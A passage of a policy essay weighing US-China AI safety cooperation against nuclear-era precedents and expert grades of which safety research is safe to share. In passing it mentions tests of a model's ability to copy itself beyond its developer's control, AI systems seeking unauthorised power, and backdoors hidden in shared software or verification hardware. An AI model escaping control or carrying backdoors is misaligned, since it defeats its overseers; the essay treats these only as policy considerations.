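Other opponents fear that talks will slow the leader. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes conversation but warns against signing anything, because limits constrain only the side that complies. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the agreed limits, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the convention that banned such weapons. Both examples concern limits on weapons, so they count against exchanging safety methods only if such exchanges tend to lead to limits. R Street fears that they do but does not show it.

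Besides capability spillover, cooperation risks espionage and sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint research could expose sensitive information, and that a participant could plant a backdoor in software the two sides built together.

The argument for an American lead is strongest for threats from the Chinese state and weakest for threats from individuals. A wider lead would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, and a 24-month lead would only delay when such a model could match today's best American ones. McGuire concedes that a biological weapon made with AI could be catastrophic for both countries and that preventing one will eventually take cooperation.

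### The former officials' reply

Former American officials who favour talks base their case on American security, not trust in Beijing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". Chu argued that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going, and that without them the United States could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives Chinese officials reason to suspect them of gathering intelligence.

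Kimmel concedes much to the critics, including that China has been slow to honour earlier promises and may mean something different by "safety". Kimmel proposes leaving export controls to the economic talks and discussing only dangers that affect both countries. That separation will be hard to achieve while the 2026 AI dialogue remains tied to the trade talks in which it began. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) similarly proposes a modest exchange of technical practices that would require no negotiation and exclude discussion of chips. This would meet most of R Street's objection, since there would be no agreement to sign.

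Talks that achieve little now may still make later cooperation easier. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds that earlier contact helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate on nuclear safety, and that a lack of such contact hindered US cooperation with China and Pakistan.

Supporters of talks disagree about chip controls. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening them in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, thinks that the controls only hasten China's move to its own chips, and that Beijing does not want to depend on American ones anyway. If so, Beijing would have little reason to use safety talks to obtain them, and McGuire's main charge would be much weaker. The evidence favours McGuire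 on this point. Chinese diplomats raised the controls in Geneva, and Anthropic cites executives at leading Chinese AI companies who name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint.

### Chinese reasons and doubts

Chinese scholars give many of the same reasons for cooperating. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University lists cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as dangers the two countries share. Sun's colleague Zhou Bo adds that people understand AI's benefits better than its possible harms, and that talking can reduce the fear this uncertainty adds to. China Daily is a state newspaper, so these remarks are better evidence of what Beijing lets people say in public than of what its officials argue in private.

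The main doubt among Chinese skeptics is that Washington wants safety talks in order to stop China from catching up, the reverse of McGuire's suspicion that Beijing wants them in order to catch up. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned before the talks that they could become another attempt to contain China's technology. In July, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

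Xiao criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks, but it is expanding sanctions and treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for serious technical discussion but has not published an agenda, which leaves the Americans to propose most of the topics. Suspicion has also spread to safety findings. After a Chinese government database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

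Xiao asks both sides to refrain from new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. McGuire wants Washington to tighten export controls while talks are under way, arguing that pressure would make Beijing negotiate seriously. An American administration could not easily follow both recommendations.

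## What nuclear safety technology did rivals share, and on what conditions?

The United States has had to decide several times whether to help a nuclear rival guard its weapons against accident, theft and misuse. It gave the Soviet Union an idea in the 1960s, and the two countries ran a joint experiment in 1988. The United States then worked with Russia's weapons laboratories for about twenty years, but it gave China and Pakistan much less help.

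### The permissive action link

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The weapon will not arm without the right code, so a thief, a rogue officer or an ally storing it cannot set it off. American officials were especially worried about weapons kept on allied soil. The Executive Office of the President's *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records that Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, drew up a crash programme in 1962 to fit PALs to the weapons in Europe.

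An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans, so the Kennedy administration wanted Soviet engineers to know about the locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech at the University of Michigan. He explained their purpose and principle but gave no circuit designs, so the speech did not help anyone defeat an American lock. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting since 1957 through Pugwash, an informal network that works to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so some experts on each side already knew people on the other. The Soviet Union later had its own locks but kept them secret, so it is hard to say how much the American example influenced them.

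China directly asked the United States for help with permissive action links (PALs) and was refused. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen. Chinese scientists there made the request, and Agnew took it to Washington. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy refused on the grounds that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. That reading was doubtful, because the treaty forbids helping non-nuclear states to acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts China as a nuclear state because China tested a bomb before 1967.

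In 1994 Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, and his colleagues concluded from talks with Chinese weapons scientists that China relied on strict procedures, rather than warhead design, to keep its warheads safe. The warheads apparently lacked "one-point safety", which prevents a significant nuclear blast if the conventional explosive goes off by accident at a single point, so the arsenal might have gained much from American help. The Americans also thought Russia might by then have given China the help with PALs that Washington had refused.

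After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal, The New York Times reported in 2007. The money paid for things such as helicopters, night-vision equipment and training, but not PALs. The treaty was a more serious obstacle to sharing them in this case, since it counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear state. Pakistani officials also feared that an American lock would contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

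In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses case studies to compare how officials decided to share or withhold safety technology. Their decisions depended partly on how complex the technology was. A simple technology can be shared as an idea, as the basic PAL was in 1962, and the receiving state's engineers can do the rest. A complex one, such as an advanced lock that has to fit into a particular warhead's electronics, also requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. Engineers from the two states then have to work closely together, and each side risks revealing something about its weapons. Ding argues that states accept this risk only where their experts have already built up some trust.

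The Chinese case fits this argument less well than the Soviet one. Contact between scientists may be necessary for sharing a complex technology, but in this case it was not enough. Contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists was new in 1982, but by 1994 they had been visiting each other for over a decade, and the Chinese hosts told Hecker they were interested in working together on warhead safety. The US government still did not permit it.

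### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union went much further in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. They wanted to settle an argument about the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the treaty, but the US Senate had not approved it, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

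The usual method was seismic. Analysts measured the strength of the waves that a test sent through the earth, and converted the magnitude *M* into a yield *q* in kilotons with a formula that van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give as

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + correction for the test site

The constants *A* and *B* came mainly from American tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so without a large enough correction the formula overestimates the size of Soviet tests. The Americans had seen the same effect in their own 1965 test in Alaska, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion. Even so, when the US Air Force's reviewers adopted a correction in 1977, they chose one about half as large as the data suggested. Between 1981 and 1990 American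 governments repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, and van der Vink and Paine attribute these accusations to the choice of the smaller correction.

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurement with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and instruments record how fast the cable shortens. Analysts estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock. The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, compared with a factor of 2 for seismic readings taken from abroad.

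The experiment took about a year to arrange. Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories came to Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats, and the two sides decided to test the rival methods on real explosions, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Open Nuclear Test Facility to U.S. Scientists* reported that each side inspected the other's test site in January 1988. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May. The first explosion was in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side used its own shock-wave method on both tests, according to a document published by the Federation of American Scientists.

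Both governments disclosed information they had guarded for decades. An American participant said that the United States had never before seen Soviet yield figures or geological data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. A former American official recalled in the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004) that the Soviet scientists in Nevada made some of the site's workers uneasy and that both delegations included intelligence agents. The governments evidently accepted some spying in order to carry out the experiment.

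Putting the cable in a separate hole, away from the device, limited what the visitors could learn but made the measurement less accurate. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The bomb's position inside its container can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. Visitors who know nothing about the device therefore cannot measure its yield well, so the host has to disclose a little about the device to prove anything.

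The Nevada result embarrassed the method's sponsors. Van der Vink and Paine, citing press reports, write that CORRTEX gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic instruments gave 140. The State Department insisted that the test had complied with the treaty, and it may well have been right, because the readings exceeded the limit by less than CORRTEX's stated margin of error. On the day of the second test, the White House nevertheless said that the experiments had demonstrated the method's effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988).

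Negotiators returned to Geneva and wrote new verification rules. Each side could measure the yield of the other's tests above 50 kilotons and inspect the sites of its tests above 35 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). The Senate approved the treaty in September 1990.

The experiment may not have been necessary. Van der Vink and Paine argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, calibrated with a few explosions of known size, would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had reached the same conclusion in 1988. Seismic stations could also have helped to enforce a complete test ban, which CORRTEX could not, since it works only if the tester announces the explosion in advance. Van der Vink and Paine believe that the Reagan and Bush administrations favoured CORRTEX partly because they wanted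 to go on testing. The US government also refused to publish the Soviet yield data, although the Soviet side had reportedly agreed to its release, so outside scientists could not use it to check the official claims about accuracy.

Paine's employer, the Natural Resources Defense Council, campaigned for a test ban and had installed its own seismic stations in Kazakhstan, but a former Pentagon official described the administration's motives similarly. Technical cooperation can achieve its immediate goals and still delay a larger agreement.

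The participants valued the contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. The experiment gave weapons scientists from the two countries their first opportunity to work together, so they started without the trust that Jeffrey Ding considers necessary and built it in stages, through talks, then site visits, then two tests with a narrow purpose.

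### The American and Russian laboratories

These contacts became valuable when the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. Russia inherited a vast nuclear complex and could barely pay the people who ran it. In 1992 Hecker visited the Russian counterparts of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The American and Russian laboratories then started working together directly. Their governments allowed this and gave the scientists considerable freedom to propose the work.

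They started with basic physics, including experiments that used conventional explosives to generate very strong pulses of power for fusion research. With that experience, they moved on to protecting and accounting for plutonium and enriched uranium, which Washington cared about most. The United States paid for much of the security work under the Nunn-Lugar programme, a congressional effort to keep former Soviet weapons, materials and experts secure.

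Hecker thinks it mattered that the two sides were peers. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, so each had something to learn and neither could easily use the cooperation to overtake the other. Russia's poverty also mattered, since a confident and solvent government might not have let Americans near its nuclear sites. The laboratories kept their warhead designs secret from each other throughout. Most of the security work ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea and relations collapsed, and Moscow told Washington that it would pay for and run its own nuclear security.

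### The American and Chinese laboratories

American and Chinese scientists knew each other for years before they had a joint programme. A Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos in July 1978, before the two countries had full diplomatic relations. One of its members, the physicist Yang Fujia, had a friend there from a research fellowship in Copenhagen in the 1960s. Yang had quiet ties to China's weapons programme and spent the next 16 years introducing its leaders to Americans. In 1990 he arranged for five Americans to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, although the Chinese knew that three of them worked in intelligence analysis. But when Chinese weapons scientists came to the United States in February 1994, the US Department of Energy refused their request to see the Nevada test site.

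The State Department approved a laboratory programme that July. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, as in Russia, and work up to warhead safety, but the State Department at first restricted the work to non-proliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six agencies oversaw it, because many in Washington worried about spying and Chinese help to Pakistan's weapons programme. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for guarding and tracking nuclear material.

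A year later the programme was over. In 1995 an informant had given the CIA documents showing that China held secret details of American warheads, including the W88, which the United States carries on submarines. A congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen the designs. After The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos in March 1999, Washington discouraged contact with Chinese laboratories, and Beijing cut off contact between its weapons scientists and their American counterparts.

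An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had more likely used it to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. Nobody showed that the joint programme had caused the theft. The informant came forward two years before the first joint project, although Chinese weapons scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1980s. The panel also said that scientific contacts might benefit nuclear safety, but Hecker says that Congress and the government ignored this advice.

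An attempt to restart the programme failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 Qian Shaojun, the Chinese general in charge, asked the Department of Energy for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. American officials could agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", because many in Washington still believed the Cox Report. Qian would not give way, because the report had also hurt China's weapons scientists, whose relatives and friends seemed to believe they had merely copied American work.

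Cooperation with China's civilian nuclear institutes recovered and produced more. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American laboratories helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive sources. The two governments also set up a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016. University scientists had more freedom than the laboratories. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. Official work has since stopped, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), an American non-profit that held unofficial talks at the training centre in July 2026.

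Hecker has a stake in the laboratory programme, which he helped to design, and he thinks ending it was a mistake. But he also supplies some of the best evidence for the sceptics. The Chinese laboratory employed about 20,000 people, of whom only about 100 worked on nuclear security and related subjects. Its leaders wanted basic science, and one said openly that cooperation would improve China's science base more cheaply. Hecker thinks China was less interested in particular American secrets than in how American laboratories trained people and organised research. Rules on classified information do little to prevent that kind of learning, and China later rebuilt its own weapons laboratory along American lines.

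The refusal to cooperate did not hold China back much either. Its weapons laboratory had begun working with Russia's in 1992 and was still doing so in 2020, mainly on science relevant to weapons rather than the security topics the Americans had pursued. Washington lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme. Hecker says the Americans do not know how much of the improved security practice reached China's military sites.

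### How far the comparison applies to AI

A lock makes a warhead harder to misuse without making the explosion any larger, but other nuclear safety measures were harder to separate from improvements to the weapon. In 1994 Chinese scientists told their American visitors that they needed a few more tests to make their warheads safer. According to research that Hecker cites, China's last tests did produce safer warheads, but also smaller and lighter ones, and a test in the week of that visit helped China develop missiles that carry several warheads each.

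Many AI safety methods resemble those warhead tests more than the lock, because sharing them also improves the recipient's capabilities. RAND therefore suggests that Washington may do better to avoid technical help and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead. That is close to what McNaughton did in 1962, and it has the same limitation. A government can explain a safeguard in a speech, but the recipient still has to be able to build it.

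A single transfer also gives away more when the technology is software. A state that received one American lock would still have had to manufacture the rest, but it could easily copy a safety program and pass it on. Useful tools are therefore easy to share, but a state cannot take back one it shared by mistake. The recipient may still need tacit knowledge, though. A file of test questions is simple in Jeffrey Ding's sense, while training a large model to refuse dangerous requests reliably takes experience that its developers may not have written down. Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch also applies to software, which can contain backdoors.

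A permissive action link (PAL) also protects a weapon that stays in a government's custody. The developer of an open-weight model gives up custody when it publishes the weights, so if a Chinese company built an American safety technique into such a model, the technique would not lock the model as a PAL locks a weapon.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons laboratories and their secrets, so Reagan and Gorbachev could order their scientists to measure each other's explosions in 1988 without any commercial loss to the laboratories. The most advanced AI models belong to companies, which would bear much of the commercial cost of sharing what they know. To arrange a similar experiment with AI, an American president would need the consent of companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a law that compelled them. The Chinese laboratory programme struggled to satisfy six government agencies, and an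 AI programme would probably have to satisfy competing companies as well.

The 1988 experiment is a better model for joint testing than for transferring technology, but joint testing is harder for AI. The two sides agreed to measure the same physical quantity, in kilotons, and still got readings of 140 and about 160. AI researchers have no comparable unit for how dangerous a model is, and a model's score depends on the tools and instructions that testers give it. Scientists would have to agree on what to measure before they could compare methods of measuring it.

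The technical gap between American and Chinese AI developers is more like the one between the American and Russian nuclear laboratories, which dealt with each other as peers, than the one between the American and Chinese laboratories of the 1990s. With a lag of several months, each side can still learn from the other. The politics are closer to those of 1999. A recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting research partnerships feed China's military and technological rise, and Hecker finds it "alarmingly like the Cox Report" of that year.

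## Which safety research can be shared without strengthening a rival?

A government that wants its scientists to work with a rival's, but does not want another Cox Report, has to decide subject by subject what they can share. Two analyses from early 2025 try to do this for AI safety research. Bucknall and colleagues graded four research areas on four kinds of risk and judged two of the areas fairly safe. RAND, in a commentary on particular safety methods, was more worried and preferred to keep American talks with China off technical subjects.

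### How sharing can backfire

Bucknall and colleagues first consider the risk that joint research will also advance AI capabilities everywhere. A state that would rather keep such gains to itself loses something even if its rival benefits no more than it does. Some gains are dangerous no matter who has them, which may be a reason not to do the research even alone.

Cooperation can also help the rival more than it helps the state that shares. This is mainly a worry for the leading state, whose engineers may pass on skills or give access to equipment that the rival lacks.

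Some projects would expose secrets about things other than AI. Researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted cyberattack could do to it, and few governments would give a rival that information. A participant could also abuse a project, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software or using shared computers for other purposes.

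These four risks do not fully cover the risk that a state reveals information about its own AI. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of a company that mentions it has started testing its models for a particular dangerous capability. Listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the models now have it. A rival could then prepare a response, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain about what it faces. Even a general conversation about which disasters are most worrying can leak information this way, for example if one delegation talks mostly about cyberattacks.

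### Grades for four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues assessed their four risks in areas where international cooperation had already begun or had prominent supporters. They rated none of the risks above "moderate".

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
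| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification research is relatively safe to share because checking a claim about a system does not improve the system. For example, a method for confirming how much computing a training run used does not make the next run better. The parties can also agree to check only properties that both already know about, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty fixed the resolution of their sensors in advance. One exception is model checking, a mathematical way of examining everything a program could do, which might reveal properties of a model that its own developers did not know about.

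The main difficulty with verification research is hardware. Engineers who design a device to report what a chip has computed may need to know a great deal about the chip, although some proposed designs would work without that knowledge. A rival that helped build the device could also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues propose reducing this danger by developing the technology in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, but they expect some mechanisms to be much easier to sabotage unnoticed than others.

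Protocols, the area with the best grades, are written statements of good practice. One might set out what a company's safety framework should contain, what counts as an AI incident, or how to protect model weights from theft. Writing a protocol mostly means recording what specialists on both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems. The drafters could start from the safety commitments that leading developers made at the Seoul summit in 2024 and from another set, drawn up by a Chinese government think tank, that 17 companies signed.

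The main objection to protocols is political, because governments and companies use standards to their own advantage. World Trade Organization rules require members to use international standards, and Bucknall and colleagues say this lets China justify imposing standards that Chinese companies had pushed through a UN agency. They regard such abuse as the exception. A protocol on protecting model weights could also do harm if it went beyond general principles and revealed weak points in existing defences.

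*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. If so, a protocol that contains nothing new could still reduce accidents by persuading developers to use what specialists already know.

Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that safety researchers use, is risky to share because it is useful for almost anything. A computing cluster built for safety experiments could also train a military model. Connecting it to existing national systems might require each side to explain how those systems work. Sharing a cluster offers some protection, since each partner is more likely to notice what the other is doing. Simple testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect package, carries little of this risk.

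Evaluations are harder to share because they depend on elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model to find out how much harm it could do. The same techniques make the model more useful. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A precise test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone who wants that skill measure their progress towards it. If the test concerns weapons, its questions may reveal what the testers' government knows about them.

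Bucknall and colleagues think rivals can still cooperate on some evaluations. Tests for false or biased answers and basic research on what makes a test reliable raise few of these problems. Rivals also have a reason to work together on tests in several languages, because no single country has all the speakers and cultural knowledge needed.

Guest and Williams also distinguish tests of offensive skills, such as helping to build a biological weapon, from tests of evasive skills, such as a model's ability to copy itself to a server outside its developer's control. They would share details of evasive-skill tests more readily, because it is hard to see how a state could use a model's ability to escape its developer against a rival. They concede that tests of whether a model can act alone might help anyone who wants to build better agents. That concession matters more now than in 2024, because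 the use and independence of AI agents have risen sharply, according to Casper and colleagues.

### How good is the evidence for the grades?

The grades are expert opinion. Bucknall and colleagues did not measure how much a safety method improves a model's general ability or how much a rival learns from a joint project, and they gave no rule for telling "minimal" from "moderate". They also did not weigh the benefits of cooperation in each area, so a low risk grade does not show that cooperation would be worth the effort. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, although the paper is about cooperation between rivals.

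The 2026 Singapore document, by Casper and colleagues, partly makes up for that. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It cites Bucknall's paper to support the view that companies and countries can often share safety research at "little to no competitive cost", much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information about aircraft. It is useful to know that people from competing companies put their names to this view, but the document doesn't independently confirm Bucknall's paper, because several people, including Mindermann and Yoshua Bengio, worked on both. The Singapore document also lists risk evaluations as safe to share, whereas Bucknall's paper puts evaluations in the riskier half.

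Researchers could replace some of this opinion with measurement. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability, and found that many of the safety scores rose with both general ability and the amount of computing used in training. A better score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a method improves safety alone. The finding doesn't prove that any particular safety method makes models more capable, since larger models may do better on most tests. A government deciding whether to share a method would learn most from an experiment that trains the same model with and without it and compares the general ability of the two versions.

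### RAND's doubts about technical subjects

RAND describes three ways in which a safety method can strengthen a rival. Some methods are directly dual-use. Training on human ratings, for example, can instil respect for freedom or the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, depending on what the raters prefer.

Other safety methods can be used to make models more capable. For example, an evaluation of a model's skill at cyberattacks consists of tasks and a way to score them, and a developer can train a model on those tasks to improve its score.

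RAND's remaining worry is that safety research could later lead to an unrelated discovery. Its example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, done largely to show that the model is safe enough to use. In a few cases this research has inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of computing power, including Chinese companies under American export controls. Guest and Williams mention a case in which interpretability research seems to have helped models handle longer texts.

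Nobody can predict which findings will turn out to be useful in this way, so a government cannot screen them out beforehand. But it gains nothing by keeping an already published method out of talks. RAND also considers the objection that China's skilled researchers will eventually discover most American methods. It replies that even a lead of months could be important, especially if AI progress speeds up. The harm from sharing a method therefore depends on how long the rival would otherwise have gone without it, which is no time for a published method and perhaps several months for a company's secret.

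Guest and Williams think rivals could safely discuss a few technical methods in some depth. One is anomaly detection, which flags unusual behavior in a system. Another is research on keeping AI systems from seeking power they have not been given, which, if anything, makes them less capable. They also recommend work on the safety of AI systems that interact, citing the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between fairly simple trading programs disrupted financial markets. If American and Chinese systems interact, neither country can prevent such failures alone. Even these discussions could reveal something about the systems the methods apply to.

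RAND would prefer talks on risk-management frameworks, "red lines" that mark dangerous abilities, and what each country has learned from running safety institutions. It thinks the United States could benefit from China's experience with non-technical safety measures. In January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system should work.

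### Where the two analyses disagree

Some of the disagreement is only about terminology. Bucknall and colleagues count protocols as technical work, while RAND calls much the same material non-technical, but both recommend it. Two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at RAND, so the disagreement isn't an institutional one either.

They differ more seriously over verification. Bucknall and colleagues would let engineers from both countries design verification methods together. RAND does not discuss verification research, but its general advice to avoid technical cooperation would rule most of it out. Bucknall and colleagues have the better argument, because none of RAND's three worries applies strongly. A method for confirming how much computing someone used cannot steer a model's behaviour or serve as training material, and it is unlikely to inspire a better model. Joint work could still expose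 hardware secrets, but practising on non-sensitive equipment would reduce that risk.

Bucknall and colleagues and RAND both see a danger in sharing tests of hacking skill, but disagree about how much it matters. Bucknall and colleagues expect the effect on AI's overall progress to be small compared with that of companies' deliberate efforts to improve their models. RAND does not estimate the size of the effect. RAND's warning has become more important since early 2025, because models are now much better at hacking and a rival would gain more from learning how to train that skill.

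RAND's strongest examples, interpretability and training on human ratings, fall outside the four areas that Bucknall and colleagues graded. A government could therefore act on RAND's argument by refusing to share unpublished training methods and still take part in verification research.

China may not want the kind of talks that RAND prefers. Quartz (2026) reported before the September summit that Beijing was seeking technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. This would be a change from the 2024 Geneva talks, to which Beijing sent diplomats. China may have become more serious about safety, or it may hope to learn something, and American officials would find it hard to tell which.

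### When safer systems cause more accidents

A safety method that adds no capability can still increase the total number of accidents, because people use a technology more when they trust it. RAND compares this to giving a rival better seatbelts and brakes, which could help the rival "drive faster and more dangerously".

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system fails twice in every 1,000 uses and that a rival state uses it 1,000 times a year. It can expect two failures. A shared safety method then halves the failure rate to one in 1,000, and the rival, reassured, uses the system 3,000 times. It can now expect three failures. The calculation is

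*expected failures = failures per use × number of uses*

so a method that halves the failure rate reduces accidents only if use less than doubles.

The extra uses may also be more dangerous than the old ones. In the same example, suppose each failure in the original 1,000 uses causes 1 unit of damage, and each failure in the 2,000 new uses, which are in hospitals and military command centres, causes 10. The improvement then raises expected damage from 2 units to 21, with 1 from the old uses and 20 from the new ones. RAND is especially concerned about military uses, where a somewhat safer but still unreliable system could start a crisis.

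American officials similarly feared that better control over launches would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, raising the overall risk. According to RAND, this was one reason they withheld permissive action links.

The race model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* includes the same effect and helps to show when it is likely to matter. In the model, once a technology is safe enough, further safety improvements always reduce the total risk. States reach that point sooner if they are bitter enemies, because enemies are more willing to use a dangerous technology anyway. This suggests that safety help is less likely to backfire for chatbots and coding agents, which American and Chinese companies are already selling, than for military decision systems that commanders do not yet trust.

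There is some reason to expect safety research to lead to wider use. Casper and colleagues call doubts about reliability and security a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, and they recommend safety research partly because it would remove that obstacle. They present greater use as a benefit, which it often is, but RAND fears the same effect. Wider use is not among Bucknall's four risks, so a protocol graded "minimal" on all four could still lead to more accidents. RAND concedes that some of the non-technical topics it prefers have the same problem.

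Some safety measures avoid this effect because they do not make AI more attractive to use. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which would make it harder to carry out an attack planned with AI.

### What both countries want to discuss

Cooperation on a subject that is safe to share can still fail if one side has no interest in it. Researchers have looked for shared interests by comparing official documents and by asking people with experience of talks.

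*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) looks for subjects on which talks could make progress, and excludes those that are too sensitive or too closely tied to existing tensions. In a related study, the same team compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own rules, in their original languages, and looked separately at the risks they describe and the remedies they favour. The team found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many kinds of people in governance, and using AI itself to improve safety.

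This method shows what governments and companies are willing to write down, which is not always what they would work on with a rival. Broad subjects such as reliability are also the easiest to agree on, and there is less overlap in the details. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that Western developers define dangerous capabilities and test for them, while Chinese developers acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, was an exception, with risk tests that had moved closer to American and British ones. This makes it a natural partner for work on protocols, since both sides would be writing down what they already do.

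Kimmel polled former American officials and participants in unofficial talks, who rated each of the twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the chance that a government dialogue would make real progress, and from 1 to 5 for value in reducing serious risks. Kimmel thinks non-state threats, biosecurity controls and weapons of mass destruction received high combined ratings because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments want much the same thing. The participants in unofficial talks, who may know the subject better, were more hopeful about nearly every topic than the former officials, who know more about how negotiations with China fail.

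The samples are so small that changing one official's rating from 1 to 5 would have raised the seven officials' average for that topic by more than half a point. Kimmel also took some of the twelve topics from the work of Siddiqui and colleagues, so the poll is not a fully independent test of their conclusions. Because all the officials were American, the poll is also weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

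Chinese sources give some support to the emphasis on non-state threats. After the 2023 agreement to hold talks, Wang and a colleague from Tsinghua University wrote *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. They expected the most useful discussions to be about subjects outside traditional military security, including using AI to fight crime and terrorism. American officials mainly want to stop criminals from using AI, while Wang also has in mind governments using AI to catch them. Some of that work could be hard for Washington to join, since the two governments disagree about what the police should suppress. Guest and Williams make a similar point about filters that block harmful requests. Chinese rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values", and the same filters could be used to enforce them.

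According to The Wire China, American media reported three AI topics on the agenda for the May 2026 summit in Beijing: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors. Neither government confirmed the list. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a similar agenda of cyber threats, AI help with building weapons, and reliability failures, but leave out autonomous weapons.

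### The most wanted topics are among the most sensitive

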